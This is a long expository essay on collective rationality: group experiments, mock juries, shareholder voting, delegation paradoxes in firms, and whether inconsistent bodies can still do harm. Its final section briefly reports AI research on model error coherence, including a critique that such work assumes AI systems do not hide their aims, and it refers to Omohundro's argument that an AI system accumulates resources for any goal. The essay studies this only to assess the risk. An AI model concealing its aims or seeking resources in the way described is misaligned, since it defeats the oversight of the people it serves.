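Psychologists say that "truth wins" in a group when any member who sees the answer can always convince the rest. A trio like this would err only when all three members would have erred alone, which would happen 6.4% of the time after a losing card and less than 1% after a winning one. The actual trios did worse than this, and the pairs fell much further short of the "truth wins" standard. A pair that settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would err as often as one person, and the actual pairs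 did only slightly better.

Oddly, people made more errors when Charness and colleagues skipped the first draw and just told them that Up had a probability of 2/3. Individuals' error rate rose from 18.8% to 30.2%, and pairs' from 15.4% to 23.0%. Perhaps people who see a winning card become too confident about the state and choose the right side for a bad reason, in which case some subjects who passed the test weren't reasoning well. But the same overconfidence should also help them after a losing card, where they made the most mistakes. Charness and colleagues want someone to repeat the experiment before drawing strong conclusions.

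### When nobody can point to the mistake

*Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reviews 25 years of research and distinguishes intellective tasks, which have a clear standard for judging the answer, from judgmental tasks, which don't. Groups typically do better than individuals on intellective tasks, especially when members recognise the solution as soon as someone mentions it. In *Effort and Performance*, groups did as well as their best member would have done alone.

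The Allais gambles are a judgmental task, in which most people take the safe million in one choice and the riskier gamble in the other. Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999), in *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?*, gave pairs gambles with this structure and found that their joint choices were inconsistent in much the same way as individuals' choices. With one exception, they also found no evidence that working in a pair made the members individually more consistent.

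This makes sense because neither choice is a mistake by itself. A member who wants the certain million can say that she likes to be safe, and her partner can't prove her wrong. Her two answers contradict each other, but a pair that discusses one question at a time may never compare them.

In *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016) separated the effects of talking from the effects of voting. They studied majority and unanimity rules in two versions of the Allais paradox and in a task where one gamble was worse than the other but the difference was disguised. Groups chose the worse gamble less often than individuals did, and both talking and voting contributed to this. In the Allais tasks, talking made no difference, so only voting could move groups away from what individuals chose. Whenever talking had an effect, it made choices more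 rational, but voting did so only sometimes.

Simple arithmetic suggests why voting can make a mistake less likely when a minority of people would make it alone, and more likely when most would. If 40% of people would make a mistake, a majority of three independent voters makes it about 35% of the time. If 60% would make it, the majority does so about 65% of the time.

Discussion can also make a group less consistent, although it didn't in that experiment. In a study that Kugler and colleagues describe, Slaughter, Bagger and Li asked individuals and groups to choose between job candidates. Adding an inferior candidate to a shortlist of two can change which of the original candidates people prefer, even though neither has changed. This "decoy" affected groups more than individuals. This might be because it gives members an easy argument, that one of the good candidates obviously beats the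 bad one. Kugler and colleagues also cite research on investment clubs, which favour shares with a good story more than individuals do, although the stories don't improve their returns.

Groups were also worse than individuals in Glen Whyte's study of people deciding whether to put more money into a failing project. But in other experiments groups were less overconfident, and knowing how something turned out distorted their judgments less. These findings are too mixed to summarise with a single number.

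### More rational or more selfish?

In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, Charness and Sutter (2012) are more favourable to groups, concluding that they are more likely than individuals to choose as standard game theory predicts. Kugler and colleagues agree about games in which the result depends on another player's choices, but note that the standard theory assumes players care only about their own payoffs.

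That assumption is separate from consistency. Someone who always splits her money equally can rank her options as coherently as someone who always keeps it. So when groups give less away or exploit a partner more readily, they come closer to the theory's predictions but don't necessarily pass more coherence tests.

Groups may also end up poorer, because they defect more often than individuals in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kugler and colleagues report several possible reasons. Members may encourage one another to be selfish, expect the other group to be greedy, or feel safer because outsiders can't tell who argued for defecting. Letting the two sides talk beforehand greatly reduces competition between individuals, but helps less between groups, who tend not to believe each other.

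### Mock juries and the price of outrage

In American civil cases, a jury may award punitive damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the plaintiff. No one can demonstrate the correct sum. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) studied how deliberation affected mock juries' decisions. When juries rated how severely to punish the defendant, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones. When they had to name a sum of money, deliberation pushed awards upwards, which the researchers call a severity shift. They think arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one.

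Deliberation made already erratic awards even less predictable, although a jury might be expected to average out its members' odd opinions. The research covered more than 600 mock juries and 8,000 citizens, according to Harvard Law School's page on *Punitive Damages*, a book about the work. In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of the book, the legal scholar Neal Feigenson lists among the book's main findings that awards become both larger and more variable when jurors deliberate.

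The severity shift may help explain the scatter. Suppose the six members of one jury would award $50,000, $100,000, $100,000, $200,000, $500,000 and $5 million. A second jury is the same, except that its last member would award $500,000. The median is $150,000 in both, so juries that followed the median would agree. If each jury adopted its highest proposal, the first would award ten times as much as the second. Real juries didn't always do this, but they tended to adopt the higher proposals and sometimes awarded more than any member had proposed.

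Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) argue in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* that legal punishments that seem sensible separately often don't make sense side by side. They argue that two habits of mind make this incoherence predictable.

The first concerns the conversion of outrage into money. In an earlier study, a simple formula accurately predicted the awards in 28 invented cases. It multiplied the outrageousness of the behaviour by the severity of the harm and by a conversion factor. Within cases of the same kind, such as personal injuries, people largely agreed about outrageousness and severity, but they had no shared idea of how many dollars a given amount of outrage was worth. Suppose two juries agree that case A deserves 50 points of punishment and case B deserves 40. If the jury in case A converts at $20,000 a point and the jury in case B at $125,000, they award $1 million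 and $5 million, so the case that both juries consider less serious gets five times as much.

The second habit is comparing a case only with others of the same kind. A fraud that looks terrible next to other frauds may look less so next to an injured child. Sunstein and colleagues tested this on 1,035 jury-eligible Texans. Each judged one case alone, then judged a case from another category in direct comparison with it. In one case of a pair, a childproof safety cap had failed and put a child in hospital; in the other, a company had sold repainted cars as new. All the defendants were large companies with similar profits, and the plaintiffs had already received the same compensation. Comparing the cases changed people's judgments, so they would have rejected some of their separate verdicts had they seen them together.

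The people in this experiment judged alone, so it doesn't show that deliberation causes this kind of incoherence. Real juries are vulnerable to it because each hears only one case and lawyers aren't allowed to tell them about awards in others. Two juries can contradict each other without either contradicting itself. In that case the legal system fails the coherence test, as a hospital board can when its subcommittees decide separately. Sunstein and colleagues therefore suggest "coherence commissions" to compare penalties across different areas of law.

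### Groups with nothing to fight over

Conflicts of value should be harder still for a group to resolve, because a member who wants something different hasn't made an error that others can correct. Most of the experiments on individuals and groups exclude such conflicts. Kugler and colleagues concentrate on "unitary" groups, whose members have no conflict of interest over payoffs. If the trios in the card experiment had cared only about their winnings, all three members would have wanted the better gamble, so a majority cycle would have been impossible. The laboratory committees that chose points on a blackboard did have conflicting payoffs, but those experiments compared theories of committee choice with one another, not groups with individuals.

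The groups in the card experiment were also tiny, and their members were students randomly grouped for about an hour. They made the same kind of choice 30 times, so the experiment tested whether they could solve one problem, not whether their decisions on different subjects were consistent. A board that meets for years can learn whose judgment to trust, but it can also develop bad habits, such as talking mainly about what everyone already knows, which Kugler and colleagues report as a common failing of groups. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed too. Groups betting on when the ice would break up in Alaska came closer to the true date than individuals did, but a study of mutual funds found no significant difference in performance between funds run by teams and those run by one person.

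Tests of revealed preference come closer to measuring whether a whole set of choices is consistent. The tester records what someone buys as prices and budgets change, and treats each purchase as preferred to everything else they could have afforded. The choices fail the test if these preferences form a circle. In an example adapted from *GARP for Kids*, a group takes three apples and two pears when it could have had two apples and five pears. Later it takes two apples and four pears when it could have had four apples and two pears. If more fruit is always better, the first choice implies that the group prefers three apples and two pears to two apples and four pears, and the second implies the reverse. An index measures how serious such failures are. A score of 1 means there are none, and a score of 0.95 means the choices would count as consistent if the tester allowed for the group wasting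 up to 5% of its budget.

The registered experiment *Collective Rationality*, scheduled for November and December 2025, applies this index first to individuals and then to groups of three and five, so researchers can compare groups with their own members. But because the groups choose second, practice by itself could make them look more consistent. A group could also get a perfect score by letting its most consistent member make every choice.

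## How firms use hierarchy and delegation to decide consistently

Companies come close to letting one member make every choice. At a furniture maker, for example, a manager sets the price of a table without a staff vote. If one person makes all the decisions, majorities can't cycle and votes can't contradict one another. The firm is then as consistent as that person, who may still choose inconsistently, as people do in the Allais gambles.

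In *The Limits of Organization* (1974), Arrow distinguished two ways an organisation can decide, by consensus or by authority. Consensus is easy to reach when the members have the same information and the same interests. When they don't, organisations tend to rely on authority, meaning that someone at the centre decides for everyone.

Bainbridge (2006), in *The Case for Limited Shareholder Voting Rights*, applies this to a firm owned by its 5,000 employees. They would need about 12.5 million lines of communication if each had to exchange information with all the others, but only 5,000 if everyone reported to a head office. Few employees would study the questions, since one vote in 5,000 hardly matters, and their interests would differ. Bainbridge cites evidence that worker-run firms tend to stay small, choose their members carefully, limit the vote to similar people and control the agenda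 to prevent cycles.

People with authority must be accountable to someone, but Arrow saw a limit to how closely their decisions should be reviewed. If B reviews every decision A makes, B is in effect the one deciding, and the organisation still has to find a way to hold B accountable.

### Why only shareholders vote

Companies do hold votes at the top, and in most American companies only shareholders can take part. Easterbrook and Fischel (1983), in *Voting in Corporate Law*, used Arrow's theorem to defend this restriction. They argued that a firm can't combine the wishes of very different voters into consistent choices, and that one that chooses inconsistently will probably "self-destruct". They considered shareholders safer voters because they all want profit. In 1996 Henry Hansmann added that a more varied electorate would make cycles more likely, so the firm might keep changing its policies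 and whoever controlled the agenda would gain great power.

Another argument, which doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem, is that shareholders receive whatever is left after the firm pays its workers and lenders, so they have the strongest reason to care how much that is.

Hayden and Bodie (2009), in *Arrow's Theorem and the Exclusive Shareholder Franchise*, reply that people who all want profit can still disagree about how to make it. They imagine three equal groups of shareholders in the internet company Yahoo!, which could merge with Microsoft, ally with Microsoft or ally with Google.

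| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Merger | Microsoft alliance | Google alliance |
| Group 2 | Google alliance | Merger | Microsoft alliance |
| Group 3 | Microsoft alliance | Google alliance | Merger |

The first group admires Microsoft, the second expects more profit from Google, and the third fears that a merger would ruin Yahoo!'s culture. The three groups' rankings follow the pattern in Condorcet's paradox, so the majority preferences cycle.

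Hayden and Bodie add that letting employees vote could even make cycles less likely. If everyone judged board candidates by whether they were friendlier to investors or to workers, the candidates would fall on a single line, and single-peaked preferences along that line can't produce a cycle. They also object that Arrow's theorem requires giving up some condition but doesn't determine which, and that Easterbrook and Fischel chose to exclude people whose preferences might cause cycles.

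A cycle in a board election would probably do little damage. The candidate with the most votes usually takes the seat whether or not there is a cycle, and one new director joins perhaps ten others. Even an entirely new board would know what the old one had started and could judge whether reversing it was worthwhile. In most elections, shareholders just approve the board's nominees.

This is a strong case against the claim that extra voters would destroy a firm, but it doesn't refute a related argument by Jeffrey Gordon, whom Hayden and Bodie discuss. Gordon defends the rule that shareholders can't decide ordinary business matters. He argues that if they could, they would vote often and on many more options, which would create more opportunities for cycles. On this view, delegation protects a company from cycles even if its shareholders disagree.

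### Shareholders who want more than profit

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that companies should serve their shareholders' welfare, which may include clean air as well as money. Meirowitz, Pi and Ringgenberg (2023), in *Voting for Socially Responsible Corporate Policies*, point out that Hart and Zingales considered a choice between two options, where majority voting can't cycle. Cycles become possible with a third option. Suppose a firm can maximise profit, protect the environment at some cost, or treat its workers better at a higher cost. One investor ranks the policies in that order. A second puts the environment first, then the workers, then profit. A third puts the workers first, then profit, then the environment. Each policy then loses a majority vote to one of the others.

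The problem disappears when there is only one social goal. Suppose a company has £10 million to divide between dividends and cutting pollution, and every investor wants as much as possible of both. None will leave money unspent, so they only have to choose the amount for dividends. In Meirowitz and colleagues' model, an investor's utility is the dividend raised to the power *a*, times the pollution spending raised to the power 1 − *a*, where *a* is the weight she puts on profit. Her ideal dividend is then £10 million times *a*. If three investors have weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, their ideals are £9 million, £7 million and £4 million, and £7 million wins a majority vote against any other amount.

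If the company adds better working conditions as a third use for the money, the investors have to choose two numbers, like the committee that set budgets for a roof and an archive. Usually, every plan will then lose a majority vote to some other plan. Majority voting may therefore face new difficulty when investors care about two things besides profit, but not when they care about only one.

Shareholders who dislike a policy can sell their shares, which a citizen or a juror can't do. The remaining shareholders might then agree with each other. But *Trading and Shareholder Democracy* (2023) finds that easier trading can also make a company's shareholders more extreme, so that extreme views prevail over moderate ones. The votes might then be consistent, but moderate shareholders would be worse off.

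### From the shareholders to the divisions

The table follows decisions down through a typical large American company.

| Who decides | What they decide | How they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Directors, mergers, changes to the company's basic rules | By vote, mostly on proposals from the board |
| Board | The chief executive, major plans | By vote, mostly on proposals from executives |
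| Chief executive | Budgets, disputes between divisions, what to bring to the board | Alone |
| Division heads | Matters within their own division | Each alone, but their decisions combine |

Bainbridge notes that under Delaware law shareholders can act without the board's prior approval only to elect directors or amend the bylaws. The existing board mostly settles even the elections in advance by nominating the next board.

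Bainbridge observes in *Why a Board?* that companies rely far more on authority than on consensus, yet are headed by a board that works mainly by consensus. A board can therefore fail in any way a committee can, including deadlock when directors disagree about probabilities or about how patient to be.

But directors spend much of their time on plans that executives have written, which gives the chief executive an agenda setter's power. *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* (Eavey and Miller, 1984) describes William Niskanen's economic model of government offices, in which this power is very large because an office can impose whichever policy it likes best among those the legislature prefers to the existing one. Meirowitz and colleagues similarly conclude that in companies, whoever makes the proposals strongly influences the outcome but still needs a proposal that the majority will accept.

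A board that sees one acquisition plan a year, and approves it, will never learn whether its members' preferences cycle.

Bainbridge, who advocates limiting votes to shareholders, thinks boards work best when all the directors represent shareholders. He points to Germany, where employees elect some members of large companies' supervisory boards. Managers there sometimes withhold information from the board to keep it from the employees' representatives, and the two sides meet separately before the full board does. This evidence is about slow or ill-informed decisions and doesn't show that these boards contradict themselves.

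Baranchuk and Dybvig are less worried about differences among directors in *Consensus in Diverse Corporate Boards*. In their model, the information a new director brings to a large board matters more than her effect on its bargaining, as long as the existing directors don't differ too much.

### Two managers and a disputed book

The political scientists Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller argued in 1985 that the paradoxes also arise below the chief executive, where nobody votes. Once a firm delegates decisions to two or more people, it faces a problem that the economist Amartya Sen identified in 1970 while studying personal freedom.

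In Sen's example, two men disagree about who should read a book. The first would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his friend enjoy it. The friend would most like the first man to have to read it, and would otherwise like to read it himself. If each decides what he reads, the first man refuses and the friend reads it, although both would have preferred the first man to read it. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) explains that even a right as ordinary as choosing what to read can lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than an alternative.

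*The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* describes Sen's result as a clash between three conditions: the rule must work for all rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and let people decide some matters for themselves. The clash can arise with just two people who each have one such matter to decide.

In a firm, job descriptions take the place of rights. Suppose the furniture maker's sales manager decides how many designs to offer, and its production manager decides how much finished furniture to keep in stock. Each manager cares only about their own bonus, which the table gives in thousands of pounds.

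| Designs and stock | Sales manager | Production manager |
|---|---|---|
| 10 designs, large stock | 6 | 6 |
| 10 designs, small stock | 2 | 8 |
| 40 designs, large stock | 8 | 2 |
| 40 designs, small stock | 4 | 4 |

More designs bring in more customers, so the sales manager gains £2,000 by offering 40 instead of 10, whatever the size of the stock. A small stock saves on storage, so the production manager gains £2,000 by keeping it small, however many designs there are. The firm therefore ends up with 40 designs and a small stock. Customers wait months for delivery, the workshop constantly resets its machines, and each manager gets £4,000. Each would have got £6,000 with 10 designs and a large stock.

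This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. It is also a failure of transitivity if we say the firm prefers one option to another whenever the responsible manager does or both managers do.

1. It prefers 40 designs and a small stock to 10 designs and a small stock, because the sales manager decides on designs.
2. It prefers 10 designs and a small stock to 10 designs and a large stock, because the production manager decides on stock.
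3. It prefers 10 designs and a large stock to 40 designs and a small stock, because both managers do.

The preferences form a circle, although the firm never held a vote.

Delegation can give a firm cyclic preferences even when each manager ranks the options consistently. Suppose one manager decides between A and B, and another decides between C and D. The first ranks the four options D, A, B, C, and the second ranks them B, C, D, A. The firm prefers A to B because the first manager does, and C to D because the second does. Both managers prefer B to C and D to A, so the firm does too. The firm therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. Adding more employees doesn't remove the cycle if each of them shares one of these two rankings.

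Firms that delegate questions of fact have a similar problem, according to *A liberal paradox for judgment aggregation* (2007). Suppose the furniture maker lets its buyer judge whether timber prices will rise, and its accountant judge whether a rise would cause a loss. The buyer expects a rise but doesn't think it would cause a loss. The accountant thinks a rise would cause a loss but doesn't expect one. So both expect no loss. If the firm accepts each expert's judgment in their own field, and also accepts whatever they both believe, it holds that prices will rise, that a rise will cause a loss, and that there will be no loss.

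Sen's theorem, like McGarvey's result about majorities, shows what can happen but not how often. A canteen manager and a tax accountant are unlikely to conflict, because neither cares much what the other decides. The risk is greatest where one manager's decision changes the results of another's, as in sales and production at most firms.

### What it costs to avoid the clash

The simplest remedy is to let the chief executive decide on both designs and stock. If she had seen the table, she would choose 10 designs and a large stock. In practice the managers have the figures, and each has a reason to misreport them, so taking over their decisions doesn't give her what they know. In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek study a firm of this kind, in which self-interested division managers know the local conditions and can say what they like about them.

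The firm could instead change what the managers want by paying each of them the average of the two bonuses. The four rows of the table would then be worth £6,000, £5,000, £5,000 and £4,000 to both. The sales manager would gain £1,000 by cutting the designs to 10, whatever the stock, and the production manager would gain £1,000 by keeping a large stock. This avoids the conflict in Sen's theorem by ruling out the rankings that cause it, and careful hiring or a strong company culture may do the same. But a manager who works late and adds £1,000 to the total bonuses would keep only half of it, or a tenth if ten managers shared the bonuses.

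The managers could also make a deal. Each would then have a reason to break it, as legislators do after trading votes, but the chief executive can punish any manager she catches cheating.

### The organisation chart as an agenda

Hammond also pointed out in 1986 that an organisation chart works much like a voting agenda. It fixes which options people compare at each level, so the same people with the same opinions can reach different decisions under different charts.

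Suppose a vehicle maker has money for one new model. Two deputies, Ana and Ben, each compare two proposals and send one to the chief executive.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Electric van | Petrol car | Electric car | Petrol van |
| Ana | Petrol van | Petrol car | Electric van | Electric car |
| Ben | Electric van | Electric car | Petrol car | Petrol van |

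If the firm is organised by type of vehicle, with Ana in charge of vans and Ben in charge of cars, Ana sends up the petrol van and Ben sends up the electric car. The chief executive picks the electric car. If it is organised by type of engine, with Ana in charge of petrol and Ben in charge of electric, Ana again sends up the petrol van, but Ben sends up the electric van, and the chief executive picks the electric van, her favourite.

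All three prefer the electric van to the electric car, but under the first chart they end up with the electric car because Ana rejected the electric van before anyone could compare the two. If she had looked ahead, she would have recommended the electric van, since the electric car is her last choice. So the chart matters most when managers recommend what they like without considering what their boss will do with the recommendation.

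Jo and Rothenberg (2014), in *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of a government agency whose head can't fully control her subordinates. Different structures lead to different policies even when the same people fill the posts. The model also implies that appointing an agency head who shares your views may not get you the policies you want.

### Dealing with one goal at a time

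Richard Cyert and James March doubted that firms resolve such conflicts. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), they wrote, "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." They saw a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, investors and others whose aims are never fully compatible, and thought that a theory that required consistent goals would describe real organisations badly.

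In their account, firms rely on a few habits. Each department works on its own part of a problem and seeks a good enough result rather than the best one, which leaves room for other departments. In good years the firm also has slack, meaning more money and time than it needs, so it can satisfy several departments at once. And it attends to its goals in turn, perhaps keeping production steady for a while and then addressing customers' complaints.

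The furniture maker might cut its stock in spring, when everyone is worried about costs, and rebuild it in autumn, when they are worried about late deliveries. Each decision is a sensible response to the current worry, but over the year the firm has paid to empty a warehouse and refill it, much as the library committee paid an architect for each change of plan.

Demand for furniture may really be higher in autumn, so a tester needs to ask whether the firm would make the same two changes in a year when nothing outside it had altered. If it would, it is wasting money. The firms Cyert and March describe can tolerate the waste because they never compare the two decisions and have enough slack to absorb it. When money gets tight, the departments are more likely to find out that they disagree.

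### Who really decides

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. The discussion so far has assumed that the same person has both. But a chief executive who doesn't know enough to choose a machine will usually approve the order the production manager recommends, because choosing blindly would be worse. The manager then has real authority over the purchase, although the chief executive could overrule him at any time.

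Suppose the chief executive studies 30% of such orders closely enough to form her own view, and the manager studies 80%, chosen independently of hers. She decides the 30% she has studied, and he decides 80% of the remaining 70%, which is 56% of the total. Neither has studied the other 14% closely enough to form a view.

Now suppose she doubles her share to 60%. The manager expects her to overrule him more often, so he puts in less effort and studies only 50%. He now decides 20% of the orders, and the share that nobody has studied rises to 20%. The chief executive has more control, but the firm makes more uninformed decisions. This drawback of the close supervision that worried Arrow gives her a reason to leave some decisions alone even when she is entitled to make them.

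The distinction also weakens the claim that hierarchy makes a firm consistent. The furniture maker's chief executive may have formal authority over both designs and stock. If she is too busy to study either plan and approves both managers' recommendations, the two managers have still decided separately, and the firm still gets 40 designs and a small stock. To prevent the contradiction, she has to compare the two plans, and she has time to do that for only a few pairs of decisions.

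The head of a furniture firm can choose which decisions conflict by changing how she divides jobs among managers. If she puts one manager in charge of everything to do with tables and another in charge of everything to do with chairs, each will weigh designs against stock, so those decisions will no longer conflict. But the two managers will now compete for the workshop, which one production manager used to allocate. Hierarchy makes decisions consistent within each manager's area and moves the conflicts to decisions that involve more than one area. Reorganising is worthwhile when the decisions split between managers affect each other less than those split under the old arrangement.

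Someone still has to settle the remaining disputes, and that takes power. *Governance and Management of Autonomous Organizations* (2026) models organisations that govern themselves and can't ask outsiders to enforce their agreements. It finds that they can't fully combine autonomy, decentralisation and efficiency, and that their best arrangement is centralised, which makes their members unequal in power and pay. Managers inside a firm are in a similar position, since they can't realistically sue each other over a broken promise about stock levels. They may all earn more under a chief executive who can hold them to their promises, but she will have a large say in how they divide the gain and may keep some of it herself.

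## Whether inconsistent bodies can still pursue harmful ends effectively

A furniture maker that empties its warehouse every spring and refills it every autumn is wasting money, but if the firm were doing something harmful, that waste might be reassuring. To do great harm on purpose, a body usually has to work toward the same goal for years, and a body whose preferences cycle has no fixed goal.

The reassuring argument is that capable bodies often stay inconsistent, and so are less dangerous than their size suggests. It reverses the argument from coherence to goals, which held that capable systems become consistent and therefore pursue goals. The reassuring argument could fail if capable bodies are more consistent than they look, or if inconsistent ones do directed harm anyway.

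### A survey of intelligence and coherence

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked 14 volunteers, all trained in neuroscience or machine learning, to help test whether more intelligent things behave more coherently. Four of them listed 60 AI models, people, other organisms and institutions. Five volunteers ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed utility function explains something's behaviour. Within each category, entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, republishes the survey alongside newer experiments.

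The survey recorded opinions, and nobody checked whether any institution's choices cycled. The judges largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have been answering different questions. A thermostat can look coherent just because it does only one thing. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that a government can look incoherent because an outsider can't follow its reasons.

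The choice of well-known institutions could also have produced the pattern. Suppose half of all institutions are clever and half are well organised, with no link between the two, and an institution becomes famous if it is either. Among the famous ones, half of the clever institutions are well organised, and so are all of those that aren't clever. Clever institutions then seem less likely to be well organised, although this isn't true of institutions in general.

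### Scattered errors and steady ones

Hägele and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't rest on opinion, so they gave AI models the same task many times and split the error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of answers around the average. Error equals bias squared plus variance, and "error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance.

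Suppose four offices handle the same grant application many times, and the right payment is £50,000. In thousands of pounds, their errors look like this:

| Office | Payment | Bias squared | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| B | 40 or 60, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| C | 60 or 80, equally often | 400 | 100 | 500 | 20% |
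| D | 49 or 51, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues tested models available in summer 2025 on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Model size had a less regular effect. In one family, the larger models' errors varied less on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share of error from variance stayed level or rose slightly. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal, though badly chosen training goals could still produce steady errors.

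RobertM (2026) objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the measure reveals little about danger. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one millionth would score as almost wholly incoherent but make hardly any errors. Office D likewise scores 100% for incoherence but is the most accurate of the four. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would score as perfectly coherent.

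This objection is weaker if the right answer is what people really want, because a system that almost never misses that target isn't doing harm. But the targets in the tests were mostly exam answers and software checks, and a good exam result doesn't show what a system would do with more power. RobertM also objects that the paper basically assumes that systems don't hide their aims.

In a reply posted under the critique, the paper's team conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety. They suggested the narrower name "cross-sample error-consistency", since the experiments tested only whether a model makes the same mistake each time. The forum post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the finding about long reasoning. A long chain of plausible steps may be able to justify a wider range of answers than a short one, in which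 case the scatter comes from the questions and not from the models. Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, but that comparison can't rule out this explanation.

The most useful result for committees is that averaging several of one model's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. If five officials each behave like office C, independently of one another, and the office pays the average of their five figures, its variance drops from 100 to 20 while its bias squared stays at 400. Error-incoherence therefore falls from 20% to about 5%. Averaging reduces the officials' individual variation but not the error they share, so the group overpays more consistently than any one of them.

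The measure also does not detect cycles. A committee with cyclic preferences, sincere members and a fixed agenda reaches the same decision every time, so its variance is zero. To find out how much harm such a committee can do, we have to trace its votes.

### Members who agree about money

Suppose a harbour board has five members and three possible projects: dredging the channel, building warehouses on a salt marsh, or putting up new offices.

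| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Channel | Warehouses | Offices |
| 3 and 4 | Warehouses | Offices | Channel |
| 5 | Offices | Channel | Warehouses |

The channel beats the warehouses by three votes to two, the warehouses beat the offices by four to one, and the offices beat the channel by three to two. The board votes separately on the levy it collects from the town. All five members can get more done with a larger budget, so they all vote to raise the levy by 10% every year.

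| Year | Vote on the levy | Income | Vote on the project | Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | £1,000,000 | | Channel |
| 1 | 5–0 to raise it | £1,100,000 | Offices over channel, 3–2 | Offices |
| 2 | 5–0 to raise it | £1,210,000 | Warehouses over offices, 4–1 | Warehouses |
| 3 | 5–0 to raise it | £1,331,000 | Channel over warehouses, 3–2 | Channel |

After three years the board is back at its original project, and the town is paying a third more. No utility function fits the board's choices of project, but a resident who ignored the projects and assumed the board wanted as much money as possible would have predicted every vote on the levy.

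The five board members want different projects, but they agree about money because it helps with any of them. Omohundro's argument about AI systems relies on the same fact, but it concerns a single system whose goal nobody knows. The members would probably also vote together against abolishing the board, since none of them could build anything without it.

This agreement depends on how much members dislike one another's projects. Suppose a pound is worth 3 to a member when it goes to her first choice, 2 when it goes to her second and 1 when it goes to her third. If each project gets the money one year in three, a pound is worth 2 on average, and everyone wants a higher levy. If each member thought her last choice was harmful and valued a pound spent on it at −6, the average would be −1/3, and all five would vote against the increase. A board of colleagues with different priorities is therefore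 more likely to keep raising its levy than a legislature whose parties detest each other's plans.

### A chair with a goal, a harmful range and sheer size

A body with no stable goal can also pursue someone else's. Cycles let an agenda setter steer a group to the outcome she wants and use its money and legal powers to carry it out. Suppose the harbour board's chief executive wants the warehouses, controls all the proposals, and faces members who vote sincerely. If the current project is the channel, she proposes the offices, which beat the channel, then the warehouses, which beat the offices, and then makes no more proposals. The board's inconsistency, which was supposed to protect the marsh, thus lets her build on it. If the channel had beaten both alternatives, she could not have changed the board's decision.

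In other cases, a group's choices keep changing but stay within a range that harms someone outside the group. Suppose the three members of a water board vote on how much to take from two rivers, and each prefers whichever plan is closer to her ideal. Their ideals, in thousands of cubic metres a day, are (60, 60), (90, 60) and (60, 90). Every plan loses to some other plan, so the board may never settle how to divide the total between the rivers. But farmers downstream lose their crops if the total exceeds 50, and even the member who wants to take the least wants a total of 120.

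In theory, a series of majority votes could lead the board to a plan the farmers could live with. But with these ideals, each vote can move the plan at most about 18 farther from the centre of opinion. Starting from the centre, the board would need at least four successive votes to reach a total of 50, and a single vote could undo them. Committees in laboratory experiments mostly stay near the centre. The farmers can therefore be fairly sure that next year's plan will ruin them, even though they can't predict exactly what it will be.

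Sohl-Dickstein himself also raises the possibility that capability grows faster than coherence falls. He suggests that what something can achieve is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A firm of ten people that applies 90% of its effort to its goal gets the work of nine, while a company of 10,000 that applies only 30% gets the work of 3,000. One commenter on RobertM's post gives the example of Google, which is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees but is certainly more capable.

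Multiplying like this is only a rough guide, because employees who aren't helping may be working against the goal. If 65% of the 10,000 work towards a harmful goal and 35% work against it, the net effort is again 30%. If they split evenly, it is zero, however large the company grows. So size makes up for disorder only when more of the staff work for the goal than against it, and nobody seems to have measured this for real organisations.

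### What deadlock, reversals and outsiders can prevent

Inconsistent bodies often fail to act, which supports the reassuring argument only for harm that requires a new decision. A committee that needs everyone's consent may never agree to build a polluting factory, but it may also never agree to close one that is already running.

Reversals protect against long projects. If dredging the channel takes three years of continuous work, the harbour board will never finish it. But a body that keeps changing its mind also tries more things, and some of them are permanent. The contractors can drain the marsh in year 2, and the vote in year 3 to go back to the channel doesn't restore the marsh. Here the cycle made the harm more likely, because a board that consistently preferred the channel would have left the marsh alone.

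Outsiders may also be able to exploit a cycle to protect themselves. Suppose each harbour board member would give up 5% of the income to get a project she ranks one place higher. Residents who want a lower levy find a friendly member to propose three motions, each combining a new project with a 4% cut.

| Motion | In favour | Income afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Offices instead of the channel, levy cut by 4% | Members 3, 4 and 5 | £1,278,000 |
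| Warehouses instead of offices, levy cut by 4% | Members 1, 2, 3 and 4 | £1,227,000 |
| Channel instead of warehouses, levy cut by 4% | Members 1, 2 and 5 | £1,178,000 |

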